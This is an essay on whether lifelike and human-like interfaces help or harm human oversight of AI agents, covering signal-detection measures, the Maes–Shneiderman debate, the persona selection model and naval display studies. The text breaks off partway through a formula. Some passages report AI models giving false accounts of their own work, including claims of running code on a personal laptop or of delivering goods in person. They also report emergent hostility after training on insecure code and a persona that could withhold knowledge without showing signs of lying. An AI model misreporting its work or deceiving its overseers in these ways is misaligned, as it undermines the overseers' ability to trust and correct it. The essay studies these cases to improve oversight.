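# Do Realistic and Human-Like Interfaces Help or Harm Human Oversight of AI Systems?

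## What interface realism is and how its effect on oversight can be measured

Interface realism is how closely a computer interface resembles the physical world or a person. Examples include a three-dimensional view of a coastline with ships on it, a replay of a robot's movements, and a talking face that delivers an AI system's answers. Designers hope such interfaces will make an AI system's work easier for its supervisors to follow. Critics worry that the same features lead people to trust a system more than its reliability warrants. Experiments can settle which of these happens only if they measure oversight itself, and much of the apparent evidence for better oversight comes from measuring something else.

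Suppose a finance manager supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. This agent pays suppliers' invoices, and one morning it pays the same invoice twice, at 10:02 and 10:09. The manager might be watching through a text log that lists the time, amount and invoice number for each action. She might instead have a status table showing 112 invoices paid, three waiting and none failed. Or she might see a lifelike character at a desk who picks up paper invoices, types, and drops each sheet into a tray.

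The manager can find the double payment in the log if she reads both lines and connects them. The table doesn't show it, because the count of paid invoices just goes up by one. With the character, whether she can notice the error depends on how the designer tied its gestures to the agent's actions. If every gesture corresponds to a logged action, she may see the same sheet go into the tray twice. If the typing is a loop that plays whenever the agent is running, the character looks diligent even when the agent pays an invoice twice.

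### The kinds of realism

The character at the desk combines several properties that researchers can vary separately. Pictorial realism means showing a situation as it would look to someone present, for example by drawing the desk, tray and paper in perspective as lifelike objects. Temporal and physical realism means showing events in the order, at the pace and with the motion they would have in the world, so a four-second payment takes four seconds on the screen. Human-likeness means the human features a designer gives a system, such as a face, body, voice, name or manner of speaking.

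An interface can have any of these properties without the others. A log that scrolls while the agent works has temporal realism but no picture. A detailed three-dimensional model of a warehouse that stopped updating at noon has pictorial realism but nothing human in it. A text-only chat window is human-like if the agent goes by "Anna" and writes in the first person. The looping clerk has a realistic office and a human body, but its timing is false. A finding about one property therefore does not carry over to the others without further evidence.

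Human-likeness is distinct from avatars and anthropomorphism. An avatar is a visible character, drawn or lifelike, that represents an AI system on a screen or in virtual or mixed reality. Some tools for supervising software agents use animated avatars. Users anthropomorphise a system when they attribute human traits or mental states to it. They may do this when reading a plain log ("it got confused and paid twice"), and they may see a convincing face without assuming that the system understands anything. People may also be unable to get the information they need from a realistic display. Researchers on naval displays use the term naive realism for misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from such displays.

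### What an overseer has to do

Whether an interface helps depends on what its user is supposed to accomplish. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), a framework by 20 researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

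Inspecting and judging come between monitoring and intervening, and it is useful to separate the four steps because realism may ease one and do nothing for the next. The finance manager monitors when she keeps an eye on the agent's progress, and inspects when she opens the invoice and its payment records. She judges when she decides whether the second payment is correct and within the agent's instructions, and intervenes when she halts the agent and recalls the money. A character who slumps in the chair when the agent stalls could alert her from across the room, but she could not read the invoice number from the character's posture. The steps also run on different timescales. A developer looking for a slow decline in accuracy over thousands of payments needs aggregate figures, which a scene of a single clerk at work does not contain.

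Gaube and colleagues also grade oversight by how demanding it is. The least demanding grade is handover, in which a person takes control once the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the overseer has to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The most demanding grade is synergy, in which the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. They add that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to take it. If the manager has no authority to stop a payment, an interface can supply at most the understanding.

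Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a comparable list for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes uses in hiring and law enforcement. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article has no rule about how lifelike the interface should be.

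The same list requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) suggest that this awareness helps somewhat. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of a flawed AI. Participants who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its incorrect suggestions less than those who read that it was correct 80% of the time, although the information is identical. In a later experiment, a general warning also gave some protection, but people who worked with the AI still made more errors than people who did the task unaided. Overseers who know about automation bias can still succumb to it, which is a reason to test interfaces by measuring how overseers behave.

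Providers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The original act set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Designers of oversight interfaces thus have between one and two years to find out what works.

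### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much research on human-like and realistic interfaces measures people's trust in the system, usually by questionnaire. Trust is an attitude, what a person believes or feels about a system's dependability. Reliance is behavior, whether the person accepts or rejects the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, point out that the two can differ. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as the finance manager does if she has 400 payments to approve before lunch. A person may also rate a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without having assessed its advice.

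Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Both depend on whether the particular output is correct, so a questionnaire about general impressions cannot detect either. Calibration is how closely a person's trust, confidence or expectations match how well the system, or the person, performs.

A rise in trust doesn't show whether an interface helps or harms oversight unless we also know how reliable the system is. Suppose that managers who watch the lifelike clerk rate their trust in the agent at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and managers who read the log rate theirs at 4.5. The higher rating may be more accurate if the agent gets 99 payments in 100 right and the log readers were wasting time on needless checks. If the agent gets only 60 in 100 right, the clerk has probably made managers' trust less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight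 of AI*, an essay in a psychology magazine, describes a related case in which patients may trust an AI's diagnoses more because a doctor signs them off, whether or not the doctor catches any errors.

Good calibration is not enough either, at least when it concerns only the system's average performance. Suppose a manager knows that her agent is right three times in four but can't tell which payments are wrong, so she approves three in four at random. Her expectations match the agent's record perfectly, but she approves 75% of the wrong payments, and only 62.5% of her decisions are right, compared with 75% if she had approved everything. She lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong.

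Researchers have behavioural measures of this ability, but few studies have used them. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and found 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, by separating acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice. Twenty of them tested novices. The reviewers counted seven studies in which interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance, five in which they reduced it and six in which they had no effect.

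### Measuring discrimination and readiness to accept

Researchers can use signal detection theory, a theory of how people decide on noisy evidence, to separate an overseer's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones from her general readiness to say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed the theory as a perspective on human oversight of AI. The method starts from H, the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and F, the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. An ideal overseer has an H of 1 and an F of 0, while someone who approves everything has 1 for both.

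The theory pictures the overseer as forming an impression of how right each output looks. Correct outputs look right more often than wrong ones do, but the impressions overlap, so they form two bell curves with the peak for correct outputs further along the scale. The overseer sets a cut-off somewhere on that scale and accepts whatever lies above it. Two formulas recover the arrangement from her decisions:

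d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 97% to 99% increases z more than a rise from 50% to 52%.

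The first formula gives discrimination, d′, which is the distance between the two peaks. It is zero when the overseer accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones. The second gives c, which measures readiness to accept. When c is zero, the cut-off is midway between the peaks. A negative c means that the overseer leans towards accepting outputs, and a positive c towards rejecting them. (Some researchers treat the error as the thing to detect, which reverses the sign of c.) The standard version assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, the rates for a person who accepts every output need a small correction before the formulas apply.

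The AI in the experiment must be wrong often enough to estimate F. If every output is correct, an interface that makes people more likely to accept the AI's outputs looks like a pure improvement.

### A worked example

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that includes both kinds of trial. Its interfaces differ in how much of the AI's assessment they display, and none is lifelike, so the experiment doesn't test realism, but it shows how a richer display can seem to help.

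Participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All 240 had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional. Each saw 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and the seller's price. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 provided the advice, assessing each listing three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. The researchers selected the listings so that the overall advice was correct in exactly 75% of cases. One group of 60 saw only the overall advice. Other groups also saw a written explanation, the separate photograph and specification assessments, or both.

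The table gives the results. The values of d′ and c, and the acceptance rates in the two middle rows, are calculated from the percentages that Mishra and colleagues published.

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Overall, photograph and specification advice | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
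| Overall advice with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| All three kinds of advice, each with explanation | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

Participants with the plainest interface accepted 67.8% of correct advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice, so they accepted 56.2% of wrong advice. The z values for the two acceptance rates are 0.46 and 0.16, which give a d′ of about 0.31 and a c of about −0.31. With the richest interface, acceptance of correct advice rose to 77.4% and rejection of wrong advice fell to 35.4%, so acceptance of wrong advice was 64.6%. The z values are 0.75 and 0.37, which give a d′ of about 0.38 and a c of about −0.56.

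Correct decisions rose by five percentage points, but discrimination (d′) barely improved. Participants mostly became more willing to accept the advice, which the rise in correct decisions alone doesn't show. A rough calculation that treats every trial as independent puts the 0.07 gain in d′ at about half its standard error and the shift in c at nearly four times its standard error. If the richest interface had instead raised d′ to 1 and left c unchanged, participants would have accepted about 79% of the correct advice and only 42% of the wrong advice.

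Mishra and colleagues reach the same interpretation in a different way. For each additional percentage point of correct advice that people accepted, they accepted 0.88 points more of the wrong advice, which is close to what would happen if they had agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right. The fall in rejections of wrong advice is less certain than the rise in acceptance of correct advice, because only a quarter of the trials had wrong advice. Across all four groups, the fall was not statistically significant.

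Displaying the separate assessments changed behaviour only where the photograph and specification advice agreed. In those cases, acceptance of correct advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0% and rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. In signal-detection terms, participants became markedly more inclined to accept advice and, if anything, slightly worse at distinguishing correct advice from wrong. Yet agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, since the AI was correct in 75% of cases whether its assessments agreed or not. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they were hardly independent. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants took the agreement as confirmation, though they could not establish the mechanism. Participants never learned the right answers, and an overseer who works with a system for months might come to discount agreement as a cue.

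Decisions improved anyway because the AI was better at the task than the participants were. All four groups did worse than the 75% that they would have scored by accepting everything. *Beyond AI advice* sets out the general rule in a small model of advice-taking: *Beyond AI advice* (2026) starts from a person who is right on her own with probability p and an AI that is right with probability q. After she has seen the advice, her chance of being right is

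pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

where H and F now count only the cases in which her own answer and the AI's conflict. The three terms cover the cases where both were right, where she was right and kept her answer, and where she was wrong and took the AI's.

In the imaginary hospital that In-Mind describes, the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. Suppose a doctor cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the AI in half of their disagreements. She is then right 85% of the time. If a more persuasive interface gets her to follow the AI in 80% of disagreements, her accuracy rises to 88%. If the AI's and doctor's accuracy rates are swapped, she again starts at 85%, but the same interface lowers her accuracy to 82%.

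## The dispute over human-like software agents, from Maes and Shneiderman to language models

Interface designers have long asked whether a program that acts for people should resemble a person. At two conferences in January and March 1997, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated how much people should leave to software. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates. Maes defended software agents, but by then she saw little need to give them faces.

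### Delegation and direct manipulation

Maes used the term "software agent" for a program that learns a user's habits and interests, keeps running while the user does other things, and acts on its own initiative. Kasbah, a system from her laboratory, created agents that bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, wait until two months were nearly up before lowering the price, and accept no less than $9. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents.

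Maes thought that computing had outgrown interfaces in which the user does everything. Twenty years earlier, a file stayed where its owner had put it. On the Web, pages appeared, moved and vanished without any action by the user, and many new users had no training. She expected these users to delegate, as overloaded people do elsewhere. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still want someone else to fix it. She accepted that delegating meant giving up control over the details, but thought users had to be able to understand the agent's actions and limits, and to bypass it when they wanted.

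Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. With direct manipulation, the user points at visible objects and acts on them in small, quick, reversible steps, and the display responds within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program drew each film as a dot, placed by year and popularity, and the user moved sliders to remove unwanted dots.

He believed that people looking at such displays notice things no programmer would have thought to have an agent look for. One display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. His team took some odd lines of dots for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found cases from drug busts in one county, all with the same charge and date. In oversight terms, they had moved from monitoring to inspection in a few clicks, because each dot led to a record.

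Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He argued that users who see and control what happens can take responsibility for the result, while talk of intelligent, autonomous agents lets people blame the computer for what programmers or operators did. He wanted the promoters of agents to show users what was happening so that users could supervise it, and he complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision as a topic.

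Maes and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they had different tasks in mind. Maes worked on problems where an error does little harm, such as recommending a dull web page. When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said that she had been working on less critical applications. Shneiderman answered that operators need a clear idea of what their actions will produce, or they will switch the automation off in an emergency. Both thought the two approaches were compatible. Maes imagined an agent that highlighted films inside FilmFinder, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms beneath a predictable interface. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz later set out principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, using a meeting-scheduling system as his example. The finance manager whose AI agent pays 112 invoices in a morning has delegated as Maes recommended,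 but the agent's errors cost real money, so she also needs the view of the process that Shneiderman asked for.

### What Maes and Shneiderman held about faces

Shneiderman thought that human-like interfaces mislead designers, deceive users, make a program harder to predict and take away people's sense of having done the job themselves. He pointed to products that had failed, including chatty bank machines and Microsoft's Bob. He also quoted an older text in which Maes wrote that agents "will appear as living entities on the screen" and convey their current state through "animated facial expression or body language" instead of text and graphics.

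Maes replied that this passage came from other work in her group, on synthetic characters for virtual environments. She called it a misconception that agents have to be personified, since most were not. She also agreed that the most successful interfaces so far had kept the agent nearly invisible. Firefly, the recommendation service she had co-founded, had no on-screen character.

Maes and Shneiderman had little left to argue about on faces in 1997, but the evidence was thin. Bob's commercial failure doesn't show that its users misjudged what the software was doing, since products fail for many reasons. Leaving out the face also doesn't make an agent's workings visible. During the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A member of the audience was taking pictures with it at the time, unaware that it focused on whatever lay in a small area at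 the centre of the frame, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not instructing him, and partly blamed the manufacturer, whose design may have lacked the right feedback.

### The case for human-likeness

People spend their lives learning to read other people, so a manager needs no training to notice that a colleague hesitates, but she has to learn what an error code means. UX Tigers, a site about user experience, calls anthropomorphism a "cognitive bridge" that helps people understand AI through human-like metaphors. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes research at Meta on agents with virtual or physical bodies and lists greater user trust as one purpose of a body, though greater trust does not by itself improve oversight.

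The argument assumes that skill at reading people carries over to programs, which is an empirical question. Ease is not enough, because people can form quick and confident impressions that are wrong. Some evidence suggests that part of the skill does carry over. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), researchers at the University of Mainz had 70 people and seven chatbots fill in personality questionnaires and write short descriptions of themselves. Human judges could detect traits such as openness and conscientiousness from a few paragraphs of a chatbot's text, though they did badly with traits related to narcissism. One chatbot gave very consistent answers when the researchers repeated the questions a day later. But these were self-descriptions, and a chatbot that consistently describes itself as conscientious may still make errors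 such as paying an invoice twice. The assumption would be wrong if overseers' impressions of an agent did not help them predict its mistakes.

A newer argument starts from how developers train language models. In the essay *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, propose that an assistant such as Claude behaves like a human character because it is, in a sense, a character. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. To predict what people in a story or a web forum will say next, it has to model their beliefs, aims and temperaments, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. In post-training, the developer rewards some responses and discourages others, which refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine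 how the product behaves. Marks and colleagues warn against attributing beliefs and goals to the underlying network, but they think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader may ask what a person in a novel wants.

The theory explains some otherwise puzzling experiments. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Code flaws and hostility have no obvious technical connection, but a person who secretly plants flaws in other people's software is more likely to be malicious. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write the same flawed code without becoming hostile, which fits the theory because a person who writes insecure code on request has shown no malice. Both results predate the essay, so they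 show that the theory fits known behaviour but are weaker evidence that it can predict new behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also cite measurements inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, where researchers found an internal feature that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying the feature increased the hostile behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. The character appears to have come from the training text, not from the code exercises.

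If this is right, an overseer who asks "what would a person like this do?" may often get a useful answer. The essay also gives reasons why that answer may not help her much with errors. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes that a person with the same command of mathematics would hardly make. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who writes a competent character but lacks the knowledge to do it well. On this account, the Assistant has human-like intentions but can carry them out only as well as the underlying model allows. Careful human bookkeepers are usually accurate, so an overseer may wrongly infer that an AI agent is accurate because it seems careful.

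Honesty raises a similar difficulty. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be sincere because he doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so someone looking for signs of lying would find none, even though the system as a whole withholds what it has learned.

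It is also uncertain how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's text about a coin toss. Heads would give the Assistant a task it preferred, and tails would give it a harmful one. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. Before post-training, the model typically gave both about equal probability. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into other characters and that the network itself has preferences. They had the impression that the persona theory remained a good guide to behaviour during 2025, but they expect that much more post-training could make it less reliable. A fair test would have some people predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from a description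 of its character, and others from its past record alone. If the first group did no better, the theory would be of little use to overseers.

### The case against human-likeness

A worried look on a colleague's face is usually related to how the work is going. People can fake the look, but it takes effort, and colleagues learn who does it. A designer can give a program any expression at any time, whatever the program is doing, as with the clerk whose typing runs on a loop. A user who reads such a character as she would read a person is relying on signs that carry no information about the process behind them.

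Words can mislead in the same way. In January 2026, several news outlets reported that xAI was fixing its Grok chatbot after it had generated sexualised images of young girls. According to Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Reuters journalists had apparently mistaken a post by Grok for a company statement. The post expressed deep regret, mentioned a failure in safeguards and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok had generated it because a user had asked for a "heartfelt apology". When a company writes that it is reviewing something, readers can usually infer that somebody there is doing so, but this statement came from a program that could not have investigated anything.

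The persona theory helps explain such cases. Marks and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. They treat these claims as evidence that models draw on human characters, but an overseer would have to treat them as false reports about what the system did. So a model may be predictable in human terms and still give human-sounding accounts of work it never did.

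Shneiderman has continued to oppose human-like agents in the era of language models. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, an exchange with the researcher Michael Muller, he objects to a ChatGPT refusal that began with "My apologies" and continued in the first person. He would have preferred it to say that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. With that wording, the user would see that a company made a decision, rather than picturing a person who would like to help and can't. More recently, in a New York Times report that FlowingData excerpted, he called the desire for human-seeming machines a "zombie idea". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* applies the point about responsibility to legislation, some of which describes tools as "making" consequential decisions.

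*On AI Anthropomorphism* also includes some counterarguments. Muller says no users of his team's programming assistant, which had a personified interface, took it for more than a very helpful "smart toaster". He suspects people reject chatbots because of poor service, not their pronouns. Shneiderman concedes that Alexa and Siri have succeeded even though they call themselves "I". According to La Nación's *Disonancia cognitiva. Chatbots que fingen ser humanos y sus riesgos*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle also thinks the pronoun isn't the problem, and objects instead to designs that display empathy.

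Muller's observation is about what users believe, but users may respond to a human manner whatever they believe. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism as automatic and unconscious, even in people with advanced technical expertise. If so, a programmer can know that she is using a smart toaster and still take its fluent explanation as a sign of competence.

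*Design for Calibrated Trust in AI*, a workshop proposal for NordiCHI 2026 by Diefenbach, Ullrich and colleagues, describes how habits learned from talking to people can mislead users of language models. Eloquent people often know their subject, and they usually give some hint of how sure they are. A language model produces eloquence by generating words that are likely to occur together, and its answers contain no reliable cue to how certain they are. Diefenbach and colleagues add that users receive contradictory messages, because the conversation invites them to treat the system as a person while the disclaimer tells them it is a machine whose every answer they must check. They doubt that disclaimers can undo the effect of the design, just as a sign asking drivers to slow down does less than bollards in the road. Vicente and Matute's experiments, in which a general warning gave only partial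 protection, are consistent with that doubt. Diefenbach and colleagues suggest ratings or visualisations that separate certain statements from uncertain ones, but they have not tested any.

This argument depends on the empirical premise that a system's human cues are unrelated to whether its work is right. Designers can make that true, as with a looping animation, but they may not always do so. For a language model, someone has to measure whether its manner is related to the correctness of its work, and the answer may vary. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that the panic seemed to go with worse reasoning. An overseer who took those expressions as a sign of trouble might have been right, whether or not the model felt anything. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association,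 argues that personifying technology is not necessarily a bias, but becomes one when it systematically leads people away from accuracy or the evidence.

### When the agent's state drives the cue

A third view follows from these objections, which is that a human-like cue helps an overseer if the state she needs to know about causes it, and misleads her if she wrongly assumes that it does. Maes's older text contained half of this idea, since her animated faces were meant to show what the agent was doing.

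Probability theory makes the condition exact. Suppose the clerk sometimes frowns when it makes a payment. The odds that the payment is wrong, once the manager has seen the frown, are

odds(wrong | frown) = odds(wrong) × P(frown | wrong) / P(frown | right)

The fraction compares how often the clerk frowns at wrong payments with how often it frowns at right ones. If the agent gets 100 payments in 1,000 wrong, and the clerk frowns at 80 of those and at 90 of the 900 correct ones, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. A frown therefore raises the odds that a payment is wrong from 1:9 to 8:9. Of the payments with a frown, 47% are wrong, compared with 2.4% of those without. If the manager rejects every payment with a frown, her d′ is about 2.1. If the clerk instead frowns at random, at 30% of wrong payments and 30% of right ones, the fraction is 1, and relying on the frown gives her a d′ of zero, however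 lifelike the face is.

A cue's usefulness depends on which of the agent's states drives it. A face that reflects the agent's confidence reveals errors only if that confidence drops when the agent errs. An agent that has not registered its first payment of an invoice will look calm as it pays the invoice again. Later training can also break the link between the cue and the agent's state. Marks and colleagues describe one option for handling emotional language, which is to train assistants always to sound eager to help and to penalise expressions of frustration. After such training, a cheerful tone would no longer distinguish an easy task from one that is going badly.

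In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) recall a check that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed half a century ago. A researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself that it understands, so he should name it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone. An experiment on interfaces could test faces in a similar way. Some overseers would see a face controlled by the agent's state, others the same face with expressions copied from an unrelated run, and others a plain coloured light controlled by the agent's state. The conditional view predicts better discrimination with the connected face than with the copied one. If the copied expressions helped just as much, perhaps because any face keeps people attentive, that view would be wrong, at least in its strict form. Comparing the connected face with the light would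 show whether the human form adds anything to the information.

### Why a predictable character does not need a lifelike face

The persona theory describes how a model behaves, which is the same whether the overseer reads about it in a log or hears about it from an avatar. If the Assistant reliably declines to pay a supplier who is not on the approved list, the manager can learn this from the text. A predictable character justifies a lifelike face only if the face expresses the state of that particular system and people judge the system's work better from the face than from a plainer display.

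The way developers build avatars does not ensure the first. Fung and colleagues describe models that generate facial and body motion, which Meta developed from more than 4,000 hours of recordings of people interacting in pairs. Such a model can learn how people nod, listen and take turns. But the training does not connect a nod to whether an agent has read the invoice correctly, and a designer who wanted that connection would have to add it.

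A predictable character also helps an overseer decide which work to delegate and where to look for trouble, but the overseer still has to check individual results, just as a manager who knows that her bookkeeper is cautious still has to check the sum on a particular invoice. Anthropomorphic reasoning itself suggests that a deceptive character will try to appear honest, so its manner is poor evidence of its honesty. Marks and colleagues recommend thinking about the Assistant in human terms, but they suggest detecting traits such as deception by monitoring the network's internal activity, not from the Assistant's manner. An overseer could read the result as a number on a dial.

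## Naval tactical displays: 3D views, lifelike icons and replay

From the late 1990s, psychologists in San Diego ran a series of experiments for the US Navy on how people read displays of ships, aircraft and terrain. The group included Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John of the research firm Pacific Science & Engineering, and Michael Cowen of a Navy laboratory. Participants had to monitor a changing situation and inspect objects in it, although they weren't overseeing an AI system and the displays had no faces or voices. The researchers scored participants' answers against known facts, so the experiments measured how pictorial and temporal realism affected accuracy as well as preference.

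### The principles that favoured realism

In 1968 the aviation psychologist Stanley Roscoe set out two principles for cockpit displays. Under the principle of pictorial realism, a display keeps the spatial arrangement of what it represents. Under the principle of the moving part, elements of the display move the way the things they represent move. On an altimeter that follows both, higher altitudes are further up the scale and the pointer rises when the aircraft climbs.

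In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) call these principles undeniably helpful in their time. Roscoe was writing for an industry whose displays were obscure and hard to use after the Second World War. A pointer that rises when the aircraft climbs helps a pilot who would otherwise have to work out whether a needle swinging left means a climb or a descent.

Later designers took the principles much further. As computer graphics became cheap, they replaced flat maps with perspective views and built displays that show each gauge's current value instead of a graph of its history. Smallman and St. John also count direct manipulation, Shneiderman's preferred style of interface, as an application of the moving-part principle, because objects on the screen move as the user drags them. One Navy prototype for air defence drew miniature ships and aircraft in a 3D scene. Its designers expected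 users to have to do very little interpretation, and users liked it.

### Shape and position

When the Navy group began, studies had variously found 3D views better than flat ones, worse, or no different. St. John, Oonk and Cowen (2000), in *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain*, thought the answer depended on the task. A perspective view combines all three dimensions in one picture, which should help people grasp an object's shape. But it also distorts angles and distances, which should make it harder to judge where objects are relative to each other.

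The same researchers had already tested this with simple blocks made of cubes. Participants saw a block either in perspective or in flat views from several sides. They were faster and more accurate with the perspective view at picking out the matching block from three real ones on a table. In another task, a ball hung above the block. Participants had to find the cube directly beneath it, then count the moves from a red cube to the ball, such as three up, two east and one north. With the flat views, they found the cube far faster and counted the moves faster and more accurately.

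Natural terrain has no right angles or standard lengths to help the viewer, so the group repeated the comparison with seven-by-nine-mile pieces of land. Participants saw each piece as a shaded 3D view from 45 degrees, a shaded view from straight above, or a flat topographic map.

In the first experiment, 18 students and employees of an engineering company imagined standing at the centre and looking towards one corner, then chose the matching ground-level view from four pictures. They were faster with both shaded views than with the map. They were also slightly more accurate with the 45-degree view, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 27 students judged whether someone at point A could see point B (the published statistics correspond to only 24). They took 5.8 seconds on average and were right 81% of the time. Those with the 45-degree view were faster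 than those with the map, and accuracy did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, 27 civilian employees of a military research centre judged which of two points was higher, and their answers were more accurate with the flat map.

These results don't quite compare realistic displays with flat ones, because the view from straight above did as well as the 45-degree view in the first experiment, even though it does not show height as vertical distance on the screen. Much of the benefit may come from shading, which a designer can also add to a flat map. But shading can mislead viewers. St. John and colleagues had to position their artificial sun carefully, because a ridge lit from directly overhead could look like a canyon.

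Colour may also have contributed to the flat map's success in the third experiment. Its contour lines ran through the spectrum from purple for the lowest ground to red for the highest, so participants could compare heights by comparing colours. The advantage may come from showing the quantity people need directly, whatever the viewing angle.

Another of the group's experiments supports that reading. In *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006), people searching an air-warfare display found information faster when it was visible without a click. Separately, they found it faster when it came in an easily absorbed form, such as a graphic. If a 3D view draws altitude as height, while a flat map shows it only as a number after a click, the 3D view may perform better because altitude is always visible. A flat map with a small altitude bar beside each aircraft might do just as well.

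### Why distances look too short

Any picture on a flat screen loses some information about position. A view from directly above hides altitude, so two aircraft at different heights over the same spot appear at the same point, but the viewer can still read their position in both horizontal directions. In an oblique view, the line of sight runs through all three dimensions, so an aircraft at a given point on the screen could be high and near or low and far. This leaves its position somewhat uncertain in every dimension.

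People also misjudge perspective systematically. *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control* (Smallman, St. John and Cowen, 2002) describes an experiment in which participants adjusted ten posts scattered across a scene until each seemed as long as a reference post. Some posts ran across the scene, some receded into it and some stood upright. Participants underestimated how much perspective had compressed the receding posts and overestimated how much it had compressed the upright ones. Of four viewing angles, only the one from straight above led to correct matches in both horizontal directions.

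The group's explanation is cross-scaling. Perspective shrinks widths and depths at different rates, but viewers apply the rate for widths to both. If the viewpoint is at height h above flat ground and f is a constant that depends on the scale of the picture, then a width W and a depth d at distance z appear as

width on screen = f × W / z

depth on screen = f × h × d / (z × (z + d))

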